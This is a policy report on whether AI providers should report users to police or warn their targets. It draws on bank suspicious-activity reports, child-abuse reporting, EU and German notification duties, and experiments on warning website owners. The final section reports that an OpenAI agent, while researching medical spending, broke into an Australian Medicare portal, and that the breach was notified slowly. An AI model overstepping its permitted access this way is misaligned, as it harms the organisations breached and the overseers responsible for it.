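American institutions filed over 2.1 million SARs in 2018, according to ABA Banking Journal (2019), a trade magazine. In 2025 they filed more than 4.1 million, 8 per cent more than in 2024 (Forvis Mazars, *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025*, 2026). Banks and credit unions filed a little over half of the 2025 reports.

The 4.1 million figure counts only original reports. When suspicious activity continues after a bank has reported it, the bank files a continuing report, and Butler estimates that these and corrected reports add about 20 per cent. That would bring the total to roughly 4.9 million, close to the 4.8 million in FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

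A few banks file most SARs. Butler cites 2019 data showing that the four largest file more in a day than 80 per cent of the other banks file in ten years. The total therefore depends mostly on what a handful of compliance departments decide. Reporting by AI providers would depend even more on a few companies, and one company's change to its software could double a national count overnight.

In Britain the National Crime Agency received about 870,000 reports in the year to March 2024, or about one for every 80 residents. The rate is much the same in the United States, although the two countries have different rules and penalties.

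Reporting rates vary a good deal within Europe. *Suspicious activity reporting varies significantly across Europe*, by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, gives an average of 254 reports per bank in 2017 for the continent's twelve largest financial markets. Dutch banks must report "unusual" transactions, a looser test than suspicion, and the country's financial intelligence unit decides which ones are suspicious. Including all the Dutch reports raised the average for the twelve markets to 545, so the looser Dutch test more than doubled it.

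### What investigators do with them

The best-known figure on usefulness comes from the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, a 2018 survey of 19 of its members. In 2017 those banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs. Among the banks that kept records, a median of 4 per cent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. That is roughly 40 reports and one or two inquiries for every thousand alerts.

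The institute wanted lighter rules for its members, and its measure understates how useful the reports are. An agent who finds what they need in a SAR has no reason to contact the bank, so the bank never learns that the report helped.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, has different interests but also found a low rate. It reported in 2017 that EU authorities investigated only about 10 per cent of suspicious transaction reports further, a share unchanged since 2006. Its figures came from national intelligence units, which don't all count the same way. Europol was arguing for more cross-border analysis, which would have given it a larger role, but police agencies don't normally gain by saying that the police ignore reports.

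GAO, which has less at stake, surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies for its 2020 review, with a margin of error of three percentage points or less. More than 72 per cent had used Bank Secrecy Act reports between 2015 and 2018. According to American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*, 59 per cent had used them to start or assist new investigations, but 21 of the country's 50 largest police departments had no direct access to the database.

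GAO's finding is consistent with the banks' survey. Most federal investigators can use SARs while most SARs go unused, because there are far more reports than investigations. Local police rarely use them. Only 4 to 8 per cent of state and local police departments asked for a search in 2018, according to a GAO finding reported by BuzzFeed News. A threat to shoot up a school would normally go to those departments.

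Nobody can calculate how many SARs help to solve a case. In a 2022 review that ABA Banking Journal quotes, GAO found that law enforcement agencies largely don't record how they use the reports. FinCEN surveys the users of its data instead, but GAO found that only 2 to 10 per cent of them answered between 2018 and 2022. In the 2025 survey, about 90 per cent of some 1,400 respondents called the data valuable, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the results less useful.

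The most recent substantive figures cover criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency. FinCEN reports that they searched the database in 94 per cent of their cases in the 2025 fiscal year. Of the investigations they opened, 11.7 per cent began with a Bank Secrecy Act filing, and SARs accounted for 89.3 per cent of those, so about one investigation in ten began with a SAR.

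Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, used these percentages to attack the whole system. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants to end the Bank Secrecy Act, he estimated that the agency opened 2,631 investigations in the year and that only about 275 of them began with a report. His comparison is unfair because it counts only investigations that began with a SAR but compares them with all 28.7 million reports, of which 21.5 million are automatic reports of large cash transactions. It also covers only one agency's investigations. Compared with the 4.8 million SARs alone, 275 investigations is about one for every 17,500 reports, which is still very few, though other agencies must have opened some as well.

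Anthony's argument is stronger when he separates reports that start an investigation from reports that help one already under way. Fox, the former FinCEN director, told a panel that he had been delighted to learn that the FBI used the data, until he heard that it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address. Anthony argues that if investigators mostly look up people who are already suspects, they could get a warrant.

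Investigators reply that they don't know in advance which reports they will need. The SAR on the decorator may be of no use to anyone in the year the bank files it, but help an agent investigate a different fraud three years later. A survey that counted follow-up inquiries only in the first year would have scored that report as useless.

Some evidence suggests that the reports help investigators. FinCEN gives awards for investigations that made good use of them, and in the 2025 fiscal year agencies nominated 37 successful prosecutions. Investigators in those cases had reviewed 16,172 reports from 1,414 institutions, or about 437 reports per case. Agencies naturally nominate their best cases, but the investigators put together information that no single bank could have seen. The FBI linked 38.8 per cent of its active complex financial crime investigations and 47.6 per cent of its organised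 drug cases to suspicious activity reports or cash reports, though a link may mean only that the suspect's name appeared in one.

The reply would be weaker for AI providers. A warrant is a poor substitute for a SAR partly because an investigator has to know which of thousands of banks to serve it on, but a detective with a suspect's name could ask the few large AI companies one by one. A database of reported conversations would save that detective some time, but it would also give the state the private writing of a great many people who never did anything wrong.

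### Customers who lose their accounts

An American bank doesn't have to close the account of a customer it reports, but it may want to. A small account might earn the bank $200 a year. If each alert on it costs $500 to investigate, the bank loses money by keeping an innocent customer who triggers alerts. In the Washington Examiner's *The Bank Secrecy Act is broken* (2026), David Ibsen, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Free Markets, argues that vague rules and harsh penalties lead banks to close the accounts of customers they would otherwise be glad to serve.

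Nobody seems to publish a count of these closures, but the Bank Policy Institute's survey gives an idea of how many people are exposed. Its members classed about 2.36 million customers as high-risk. They filed SARs on a median of roughly 6 per cent of them, and law enforcement inquired about 0.3 per cent of them, or about one customer for every twenty reported. A bank once wrongly reported even Bob Dole, the former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate, for money laundering.

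Banks can also close an account instead of reporting it. ACAMS quotes a specialist on Switzerland who says that banks there may file few reports but sometimes drop customers they suspect. An honest customer then has to find another bank without knowing what went wrong, while a dishonest one moves on without investigators finding out. AI companies' preference for bans over disclosure has the same drawback.

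### Reforms, and reports written by AI

American regulators have started to weaken the incentive to over-report. FinCEN's October 2025 guidance, which freed banks from recording why they didn't file, also told them that a cash transaction close to the $10,000 reporting level isn't suspicious for that reason alone, and that they need not run a separate review after each SAR to see whether the activity has continued. These changes make it easier not to file, which raises the level of suspicion at which banks report without changing the fine for failing to do so. Butler points out that the published annual totals never included continuing reports, so a fall in their number won't show up there.

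Under the rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026, regulators would generally reserve major penalties for significant or systemic failures, so one missed report would be much less likely to bring a fine. If that chance fell tenfold, the bank's threshold for filing would rise tenfold. The effect depends largely on whether banks believe regulators will show this restraint, because examiners would still visit and a bank can't know beforehand which of its failures a regulator will call systemic.

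Congress is considering the STREAMLINE Act, a bill from Senator Tim Scott that would raise the dollar limits for reporting. GAO (2020) estimated that doubling the limits would have cut SARs by 21 per cent in 2018 and cash reports by 65 per cent. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they feared losing information that helps their investigations, but they may be too worried about cash reports. GAO (2024) calculated that the $10,000 limit, adjusted for inflation, would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have removed at least 90 per cent of cash reports each year since 2014. It concluded that FinCEN could reduce the number of unused cash reports without making the rest less useful to the police. An AI reporting duty would have no dollar limit to raise, so lawmakers would have to reduce the number of reports by narrowing the kinds of harm that count.

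While these reforms try to reduce filing, software is making it cheaper. Butler expects a surge in reports over the next two to four years from systems of AI agents, which can take a case from the first alert to the finished report. A team that now gets through a handful of cases a week might manage dozens. Richards thinks this guarantees more SARs but not necessarily better ones. AUSTRAC, the Australian regulator that receives such reports, has already warned about ones written by AI. Twenty years ago, Takáts noted that technology would probably make reporting cheaper and that governments might have to introduce or raise fees to compensate. In the threshold calculation, cutting the cost of a report from $500 to $50 has the same effect as raising the fine from $5 million to $50 million.

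AI providers would have the cheapest reports from the start, because they already have software that can read conversations and write the reports. Suppose a report costs a dollar, the fine for missing an attacker is $5 million, and the police are sure to find out which chatbot an attacker used. Reporting a user then costs less than risking the fine if the chance that the user is planning violence is above 1 in 5 million. In the earlier example of a billion users, one in a million was planning violence, so a provider that considered only the fine would report every user. A real company would stop long before that for fear of losing customers, provided the customers could find out about the reports.

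## Reports that online services already have to make

Companies that carry messages, photographs and posts are closer to AI providers than banks are, because they deal with what users write and share rather than payments. The law already makes some of these companies report their users. American law requires reports of child sexual abuse material, and EU law requires reports of threats to life and safety. Germany also passed a law in 2021 that would have required social networks to send criminal posts to the police.

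### Child sexual abuse material in the United States

Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (section 2258A), an online company must report an apparent child sexual exploitation offence as soon as reasonably possible after it has actual knowledge of the facts. The report goes to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The law doesn't require companies to look for these offences, which matters a great deal under American search law.

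The U.S. Code also allows companies to report signs that somebody is planning or about to commit such a crime, but doesn't require it. The REPORT Act of May 2024 added child sex trafficking and online enticement to the offences companies must report, but left reporting of planned offences optional. A company that found one user storing an illegal photograph and another planning to take one would have to report only the first.

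NCMEC reviews the reports and passes them on. In the United States, most go to the Internet Crimes Against Children task forces, which are regional police units. According to Lawfare, a task force may investigate a report, close it, or send it to local police. NCMEC is therefore a working example of the triage body that Van Dort wants for threats.

According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, the CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, containing more than 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Reports had fallen from 36.2 million in 2023 to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because NCMEC had begun letting companies combine reports about the same viral file.

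Reports connected with generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, by NCMEC's count. Most of the 2025 reports do not reflect a rise in AI-made abuse images. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them, and none contained anything the police could act on. Among the other 400,000 or so, NCMEC counted more than 30,000 in which a user tried to generate abuse images by uploading a file, and more than 7,000 in which users had generated or possessed them. More than 12,000 concerned material that companies had found in their training data.

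OpenAI's 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 average about 700 a day. The company has said it reports users' requests as well as their uploads, according to *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. So at least one chatbot company already has the staff and software to send large numbers of reports about users, though deciding which threats should be reported is a different problem.

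### A million reports without a suspect

Amazon had scanned AI training data that it obtained from outside sources. The software compared each file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, with hashes of known abuse images. All of the reports flagged such matches, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Matches aren't always right, and The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) notes that later checks don't confirm every report.

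Amazon counted 1,120,171 reports of suspected material in 2025 and 26,500 of confirmed material. In 2024, the company and all its subsidiaries sent 64,195 reports. Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the new volume "an outlier" and said it raised questions about where the data came from.

Amazon didn't answer those questions. It told Engadget that when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, it warned NCMEC that the reports would not contain enough information to act on, because third parties had supplied the data (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*). Amazon kept the channel separate so that these reports wouldn't dilute its others.

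The police therefore had a picture but no account, uploader or location. The statute has no exception for reports that nobody can use, so Amazon had good reason to send them. A duty to report threats could easily produce unusable reports too, for instance if a provider had to report every violent post it found in its training data. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring a report only when the provider has useful information about who the user is or whom they are targeting.

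### Which report to open first

Reports that do identify an account are still hard to rank. For *Perspectives from Platforms, NCMEC, and Law Enforcement on the CyberTipline* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues interviewed 66 people and spent three days at NCMEC's headquarters, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's summary, *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*. The number of reports overwhelmed officers, but the researchers concluded that the main problem was working out which ones were urgent.

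Suppose an officer has two reports, each about a user who uploaded a single illegal file. One leads to a man who is abusing a child, and the other leads nowhere. In Stanford Law School's published discussion *Stanford Internet Observatory’s CyberTipline Report*, the researchers said the officer could not have known from two such reports which to investigate first.

The researchers put part of the blame on companies, which often send incomplete reports. NCMEC's technology also made sorting reports harder than necessary. American search law adds another delay, because an officer may need a warrant to open a file that nobody at the company has looked at, and the report may then turn out to be worthless.

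Many of the people interviewed still thought the system enormously valuable, and one called it "worth nurturing, preserving, and securing". The interviews are good evidence of where the work gets stuck, since officers, companies and NCMEC staff were all interviewed. But they can't measure how many urgent cases the police miss, or how many children they reach in time because of a report.

The REPORT Act became law two weeks after the Stanford study came out. Companies must now keep the material they report for a year instead of 90 days, so the evidence is more likely to still exist when an officer with a backlog looks for it. The act also raised the maximum fine for a first wilful failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest companies. If companies file defensively, as banks do, the larger fine will lead to more weak reports. Neither change helps an officer choose between two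 reports that look the same, and the number of AI-related reports has since grown more than twentyfold.

### Threats to life under EU law

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act is much closer to what lawmakers have in mind for AI providers. When a hosting service becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to somebody's life or safety, it must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities of the country concerned and give them all the relevant information it has. The crime may have happened already, be under way, or be "likely to take place". If the service can't tell which country is concerned, it can notify the authorities where it is established, Europol, or both.

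Article 18 doesn't require the danger to be imminent. If Van Rootselaar had lived in France, the issue in June 2025 would have been whether her conversations raised a suspicion that she was likely to commit a violent crime. That is a looser test than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI was looking for, although a reviewer could still have decided that her conversations didn't meet it.

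It isn't clear that the duty applies to chatbots. The Act came into force on 16 November 2022, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It defines hosting as storing information provided by a user, at the user's request. A provider that keeps old conversations and uploaded files so that users can return to them seems to fit that definition. The provider could argue, though, that people use a chatbot to get a reply and that the storage is incidental.

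Article 18 most plausibly covers uploaded files and customised chatbots that users share with others, and least plausibly covers requests from business customers that the provider doesn't keep. Classifying a chatbot as a search engine, another category in the Act, wouldn't settle the matter, because Article 18 applies only to hosting services. The EU could remove the doubt by naming chatbots in the text. Until it does, a provider can reasonably argue that it doesn't have to report.

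### Few notices, and hardly any about killing

The best figures on Article 18 come from Germany, where the federal criminal police, the Bundeskriminalamt, runs a portal for the notices. The German government's 2025 report to parliament, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*, lists 16 notices in the last three months of 2023 and 1,773 in 2024. Two chat sites, Knuddels and Deutscher Chat, and the server rental company Hetzner sent 87 per cent of them. No dedicated chatbot company appears among the senders.

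The very largest platforms, such as Facebook and TikTok, sent the BKA 82 notices under the EU duty in 2024. In the same year, NCMEC forwarded 127,359 child-abuse reports from very large platforms to the German police. The German government suspects that these companies aren't fully meeting the EU duty, but it also blames the duty's wording, which it calls "very vague". The government's count of 82 may be too low, because a company can notify another German authority instead of the BKA, and the BKA may not recognise an unlabelled notice.

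The police judged 71 per cent of the 2024 notices relevant to their work and could identify a responsible local authority for 64 per cent. The government attributes much of the shortfall to notices that were badly structured or lacked information. The standard for "relevant" is low, because it means only that the content might amount to a crime or that the user might be suicidal. The police can judge a notice relevant without knowing whether anyone was in danger.

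Most of the notices were about sexual offences. Over the whole period from October 2023 to December 2024, the police classed 1,253 notices as potentially criminal:

| Type of offence | Notices |
|---|---|
| Sexual offences | 1,055 |
| Offences against personal freedom, which include threats | 62 |
| Offences against life | 7 |
| Bodily harm | 3 |
| All other offences | 126 |

In fifteen months, companies sent the BKA seven notices about killing, in a country of more than 80 million people. Yet a company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. In Takáts's model, fines that large would produce a flood of reports if companies expected to pay them. They probably don't expect to, because a regulator would have trouble proving that a company had broken such a vague rule.

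The European Commission has started to look at the wording of Article 18 of the Digital Services Act, and ran a consultation from November 2025 to January 2026. BSA, a software industry group, quotes the Commission's admission that the article "remains open for interpretation" on which crimes count in its reply, *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA*. The Commission published its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* in March 2026. Pivaty and Wolters (2022), in *The obligation to notify suspicions of criminal offences*, had already examined the duty as part of a wider trend of private companies taking on criminal law enforcement work.

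### Germany's duty to send posts to the police

Germany had tried a broader duty before Article 18 took effect. From 1 February 2022, its 2021 law required social networks with more than two million registered users in the country to send certain posts to the BKA. According to Etteldorf (2022), in *Cologne Administrative Court*, the duty applied when a user had complained about a post, the network had removed or blocked it, and there was concrete evidence of an offence on a list that included child pornography, coercion and threats to the democratic state. The network would then send the post with the author's username, IP address and time of last use.

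Banks must keep their reports secret from the customer. By contrast, under a German draft reproduced in the University of Bonn's *NetzDG Synopse*, the social network would have told the user about the report after 14 days, unless the police asked for a delay to protect an investigation or somebody's safety. An AI law could do the same. A user whom the police had cleared would then learn of the mistake and could complain, but the notice would also alert some guilty users.

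German police expected about 250,000 reports a year, leading to 150,000 new criminal proceedings. In May 2022, three months after the duty began, none of the networks it covered had connected to the police's system, according to the Bundesregierung's *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022).

Google and Meta sued the German government over its online hate-speech law. According to Reuters' *German court rules against online hate-speech law* (2022), user data could reach the police under the law before it was clear that anyone had committed a crime. The companies argued that people who had posted nothing illegal might end up in police databases, and that the fear of this would discourage lawful speech.

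On 1 March 2022 the Cologne Administrative Court ruled that the two companies didn't have to comply. EU law generally lets an online company follow the rules of the member state where it is established, which for both was Ireland. Germany could have sought an exception, but it had neither consulted as the rules required nor shown that the matter was an emergency. So the ruling leaves open whether a reporting duty of this kind violates privacy or free speech.

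The government didn't appeal, and it applied the court's reasoning to other networks too. Any EU country that wanted its own reporting duty for AI providers would probably face the same obstacle, since OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European users through Irish companies. An EU-wide rule would avoid it. In May 2024, Germany replaced its duty with section 13 of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*, under which the BKA receives Article 18 notices and the government must report on them every year.

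The BKA had opened a central office to handle the large number of posts expected. According to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025), the office received 36,015 reports in the eighteen months to mid-2025, about a tenth of the rate the police had planned for. Most came from "trusted flaggers", organisations that a regulator has approved for their expertise in spotting illegal content. They sent 6,073 of the 6,241 reports in the second quarter of 2025.

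The office judged 86 per cent of the reports criminally relevant and could identify a responsible authority, or a likely location abroad, for 87 per cent of the cases it processed. Both rates are well above those for companies' own notices under Article 18, but the comparison is loose because the flaggers mostly report public posts containing insults or banned symbols, which are easier to judge than threats. The office also tells its partners each month which reports were useful, and American banks have long wanted feedback of this kind.

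Trusted flaggers couldn't do this for chatbots, because only the user and the provider can see a private conversation. But the monthly feedback would be easy to adopt, and a provider's reviewers would learn more from it than from the occasional case that reaches the news.

An older part of the same German law offers evidence on whether companies overreact to the threat of fines. It required networks to remove illegal posts quickly, and critics predicted that they would delete lawful ones to be safe. A government evaluation in 2020 found no sign that they were doing so systematically. Later research, which also counted removals under the networks' own rules, did find signs of it. The later method is probably better at detecting the problem, because a network that deletes a lawful post for fear of a fine can say the post broke its own rules.

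### Recognising a file and judging a plan

| Scheme | Trigger | Recipient | Volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 2258A | Actual knowledge of an apparent offence | NCMEC, which forwards reports to police | 21.3 million in 2025 | Officers value the system but struggle to pick out urgent reports |
| Article 18, in Germany | Suspicion of a past, present or likely crime against life or safety | Police or judicial authorities | 1,773 in 2024 | 71 per cent relevant to police |
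| German duty on social networks | A complaint, a removal and concrete evidence of a listed offence | BKA | About 250,000 a year expected | No network had connected before the government gave way |

Section 2258A is the only one of these schemes that works on a large scale, which makes it an obvious model for reporting threats. Much of its success comes from the kind of evidence involved. Once someone has established that an image is illegal, software can recognise copies of it by their hashes. Reviewers don't have to work out what the user meant, because possessing the image is usually a crime whatever the reason.

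Suppose software checks a billion files, of which one in a million is a known illegal image. If it finds 90 per cent of those and wrongly matches one lawful file in a billion, it will flag 900 illegal files and about one lawful one. In the earlier invented example of a billion users, 900 correct flags for planned violence came with about a million wrong ones. Real image matching sometimes makes more wrong matches than this, and a new image has no hash on file, so a person or a less reliable program has to judge it. Still, no database could list known plans for violence, because the same sentence can come from a killer, a novelist or an angry teenager.

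Section 2258A covers text as well as images. Online enticement consists largely of messages, and OpenAI reports users who only ask for abuse material. In these cases the words are themselves the offence, or an attempt at it, and the reviewer can judge what the user has already done. But somebody who describes a school shooting to a chatbot may not have committed any crime yet, so the reviewer has to predict whether they will become violent.

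Computer intrusion is closer than planned violence to the child-abuse cases, because an intruder may commit part of the crime through the model. Section 2258A is therefore a reasonable guide to reporting intrusions but a poor guide to reporting planned violence.

A body that received reports of threats would have a harder job than NCMEC, because it would have the same trouble deciding which reports were urgent and would also have to work out which users meant what they wrote. Article 18 should be a closer comparison because it covers crimes that haven't happened yet. But the German count includes only 72 notices about killing, bodily harm and offences against personal freedom, and the government's report doesn't record whether the police prevented any crimes as a result.

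## Warning the target directly

The reporting schemes described so far send information to the state or to a body that works with it. The target finds out only if an investigator decides to tell them. Under a notification duty, the provider would warn the target directly. The dental supplier in the invented example could get a phone call on Friday afternoon, four days before the clerk pays the false invoice.

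The call helps only if the firm receives it, believes it and can act on it. Computer scientists have measured how often similar warnings work, because they regularly find weaknesses in strangers' systems and have to decide how to tell the owners.

### Experiments on warning strangers

In most of the experiments, researchers scan the internet for systems with a particular weakness, warn a random selection of the owners, and use the rest as a control group. They then check which owners repair their systems. Many owners would update their software anyway, and without a control group researchers would credit the warning for those repairs.

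*You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) studied about 310,000 machines with one of three security problems, including factory control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. The researchers varied whom they contacted, how much detail they gave and whether they translated the message. A detailed message sent straight to the network's registered contact worked best, and got an extra 11 per cent of contacts to act compared with the control group. Most contacts still did nothing, and a second message didn't help.

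In the same year Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, divided 44,790 vulnerable websites into five equal groups. They wrote to one group at standard addresses such as "security@" and to another at the address on the domain's registration. For the third group they asked the hosting company to pass the message on, and for the fourth they asked a trusted body such as a national computer emergency team. The fifth group was the control. Nearly all the sites had old flaws in WordPress, a popular program for building websites, that an ordinary update would fix. The other 925 had a flaw that the researchers had found themselves and that the owners almost certainly didn't know about.

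Two years later Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Didn't You Hear Me?*, tried six versions of an email on more than 24,000 sites, some with WordPress flaws and others that had accidentally left their source code public. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Tell Me You Fixed It*, worked with an internet provider that emailed some home customers about an insecure device and put others in "quarantine", which restricted their connection until they dealt with the notice. Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, contacted the owners of 4,754 websites about a privacy setting that exposed them to legal liability.

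| Experiment | Problem | Repaired after a warning | Repaired without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | Flaw unknown to the owner | 12.6% | 2.2% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016 | WordPress flaws | 25.8% | 23.3% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | Exposed source code | 24% | 13% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2018 | WordPress flaws | 16.5% | 14.2% |
| Çetin and colleagues | Insecure home devices | 76% by email, 87% in quarantine | Over half |
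| Maass and colleagues | Unlawful privacy setting | 56.6% | 9.2% |

In the 2016 study, warnings made the most difference when owners had no other way of finding out. The owners of the 925 sites were almost six times as likely to fix the flaw if warned, while the WordPress owners were barely more likely to. The sixfold figure slightly overstates the effect, because nine of the warned sites shared a faulty component that its maker repaired for all of them at once, and no site in the control group used it. Without those nine, about 11 per cent of the warned owners fixed the flaw, still roughly five times the rate in the control group.

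The target of a planned crime is usually in the same position as those 925 owners. The dental firm, for example, has no routine update that would protect it from a fraudster it has never heard of. But seven out of eight warned owners didn't fix the flaw, so a law that only required providers to send an email would leave most targets no safer.

These warnings were about weaknesses that somebody might exploit. A warning that a particular person is planning an attack should be harder to ignore, and warnings about more serious dangers seem to work better. Stock and colleagues cite an earlier study in which warnings about Heartbleed, a flaw that made headlines in 2014, raised the number of repaired servers by about half.

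Google's records of 760,935 website hackings in 2014 and 2015 are closer still to the AI case, because the attacks had already happened. Most owners who discussed the hacking with Google hadn't known about it until they got a message or saw a warning. More than 75 per cent of sites recovered when Google contacted the owner directly, compared with 43 per cent when it only marked the site in its search results. But Google could directly contact only owners who had signed up for its messages. They were probably more careful to begin with, so the messages may explain only part of the gap.

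### Why warnings went unread

In 2016, Stock and colleagues sent reports on 35,832 sites, but most never reached anyone who could use them. Recipients opened 2,064 of the reports, or 5.8 per cent, and about 40 per cent of the owners who read one fixed the problem. Every email bounced for half of the WordPress sites in the group contacted at standard addresses. About a fifth of the domain registrations listed no email address.

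Spam filters stopped many of the rest. In the 2018 experiment, recipients opened 10 per cent of the tracked messages sent to Google's mail servers, against 37 per cent of those sent to providers other than Google and Microsoft. The obvious address for a warning, "security@", was the least useful, because 85 per cent of the first emails to it bounced. Some websites now publish a security contact in a standard file called security.txt, but Poteat and Li (2021) tracked its use for 15 months and found faults in the details that sites gave. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) describes finding a reliable contact as a problem researchers have still not solved.

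People who did see the emails often distrusted them. One owner told Stock and colleagues that they "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Others objected to the link, since security training teaches people not to click on links from strangers. An AI provider's warning would be especially hard to trust, because the dental firm would get an unexpected email from a company it doesn't deal with, saying it is about to get a fraudulent email from a company it does deal with.

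It isn't clear how much the sender's name matters. Fourteen people in the 2018 survey complained that they didn't know the sender or that it had no established reputation, but an earlier experiment by Çetin's group found that hacked websites recovered at much the same rate whoever wrote to them. A digital signature proving who had sent the email didn't help either. In Maass and colleagues' experiment, 76.3 per cent of owners fixed the privacy setting after a letter from a legal research group that described it as a legal problem, compared with 33.9 per cent after an email from computer scientists that described it as a privacy problem. The two messages differed in medium, sender and wording, so the comparison can't show which of these persuaded people, but it suggests that owners act when they can see what they stand to lose.

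Go-betweens had a mixed record in 2016. Eighteen of the 20 national emergency teams replied, but ten of them never opened a report, and the researchers suspect that those teams didn't pass the warnings on. The five hosting companies responsible for the most sites also opened none. Other hosts overreacted and threatened to take down the websites of customers who didn't fix the flaws quickly. A closed community of security professionals who already trusted one another was far more useful. It accounted for about half of the reports on the lesser-known flaw that the trusted bodies opened.

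The researchers also telephoned 46 owners who hadn't reacted to the emails, and eight then opened the report. The calls took ten hours, or about 13 minutes each, plus two or three minutes to look up each number. Stock and colleagues concluded that this took too much effort for campaigns covering thousands of sites. AI providers would have far fewer calls to make. If each of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in a year had ten identifiable targets, phoning them all at that pace would take about 2,150 hours, a little more than one employee's working year. Explaining a planned break-in would take longer than explaining a website flaw, but even an hour per target would occupy only about five people.

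### Warnings that governments and companies already send

Several organisations already warn people who don't know that somebody is attacking them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI, Apple, Google and WhatsApp run the best-known warning programmes.

| Sender | Whom it warns | Scale, by the sender's count | How a recipient can check the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
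| CISA | Organisations that ransomware gangs have just broken into | More than 1,200 warnings in 2023 and 2,100 in 2024 | Ring the agency's public number |
| FBI, in Operation Level Up | People paying into fake cryptocurrency investments | About 8,100 people by the end of 2025 | Ring the local FBI office |
| Apple | Customers whom buyers of commercial spyware have targeted | Customers in more than 150 countries since 2021 | Sign in to their Apple account, where the same notice appears |
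| Google | Account holders whom government-backed hackers have targeted | More than 50,000 warnings in 2021 by mid-October | Open their Google account directly |
| WhatsApp | Users whom spyware operators have targeted | About 1,400 people in 2019 and about 90 in January 2025 | Read the message inside the app |

Ransomware gangs lock an organisation's files and demand money to unlock them. They often spend hours or days inside the network before locking the files, which leaves time for a useful warning. When security researchers and technology companies see a gang break in somewhere, they tell CISA, and the agency's regional staff contact the victim. An AI provider could do something very similar, since it too may see an intrusion before the victim does. As with Anthropic's notices to hacked organisations, the warning usually comes after the break-in but may still come before the worst of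 the damage.

CISA also warns organisations whose systems have weaknesses that ransomware gangs often exploit. It sent 1,754 of these notices in 2023 and found that the owners had protected or disconnected 852 of the devices, or 49 per cent. That is a higher rate than in most of the email experiments, and a call or message from a government agency probably persuades more owners than an email from a university. But CISA had no control group. About a quarter of the WordPress owners in the 2016 experiment fixed their sites within a month without any warning, so some of the 852 would have acted anyway.

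If CISA can't tell who owns a vulnerable system, it can subpoena the internet provider for the name. An AI provider has no such power, so it would have to rely on what the user typed and on public directories.

In Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, FBI agents contact people who are being defrauded through fake cryptocurrency investments. The fraudsters typically befriend someone online, persuade them to invest and show them invented profits so that they keep paying. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, which investigators can use to find other people sending money to the same place. By the FBI's count, about 77 per cent of the people contacted didn't know they were being defrauded, and the calls saved them more than $500 million. The savings depend on a guess about how much more each person would have paid, but the 77 per cent figure is good evidence that a target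 often can't discover the danger alone. The news can also be devastating, and in the first year agents referred 42 people for suicide intervention.

Fraudsters also pose as the FBI, so a sceptical person should hang up and ring the local office on its published number to check the warning. Apple also lets customers confirm a warning independently, by displaying it when they sign in to their account in the usual way. Its notices never ask customers to click a link, open a file or give a password, which addresses the objection to links that some of Stock's recipients raised. An AI provider could publish a telephone number for checking warnings, leave links out of its messages, and put all the useful advice in the first message.

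Apple, Google and WhatsApp can warn targets more easily than an AI provider can, because the targets are their own customers and they already have a way to reach them. The dental firm may have no account with the provider. If one of its employees does, the provider could show that person a message in the chatbot, but it would have to search its customers' accounts to find somebody who had done nothing wrong. For computer intrusions, it would usually be better to phone the firm, and to tell CISA or the equivalent national agency at the same time in case nobody answers.

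### A warning that took 83 days

In 2026 OpenAI was very late in warning an Australian government agency about an intrusion. OpenAI's own AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, did the harm, so unlike the other cases in this report, this one involved no user. The case is useful here only as evidence of how slowly a provider can warn an outside organisation.

According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after looking back through billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to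 detect the breach and at least 29 more to notify the agency.

The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nothing until nine days after the email. Kobie (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long". OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

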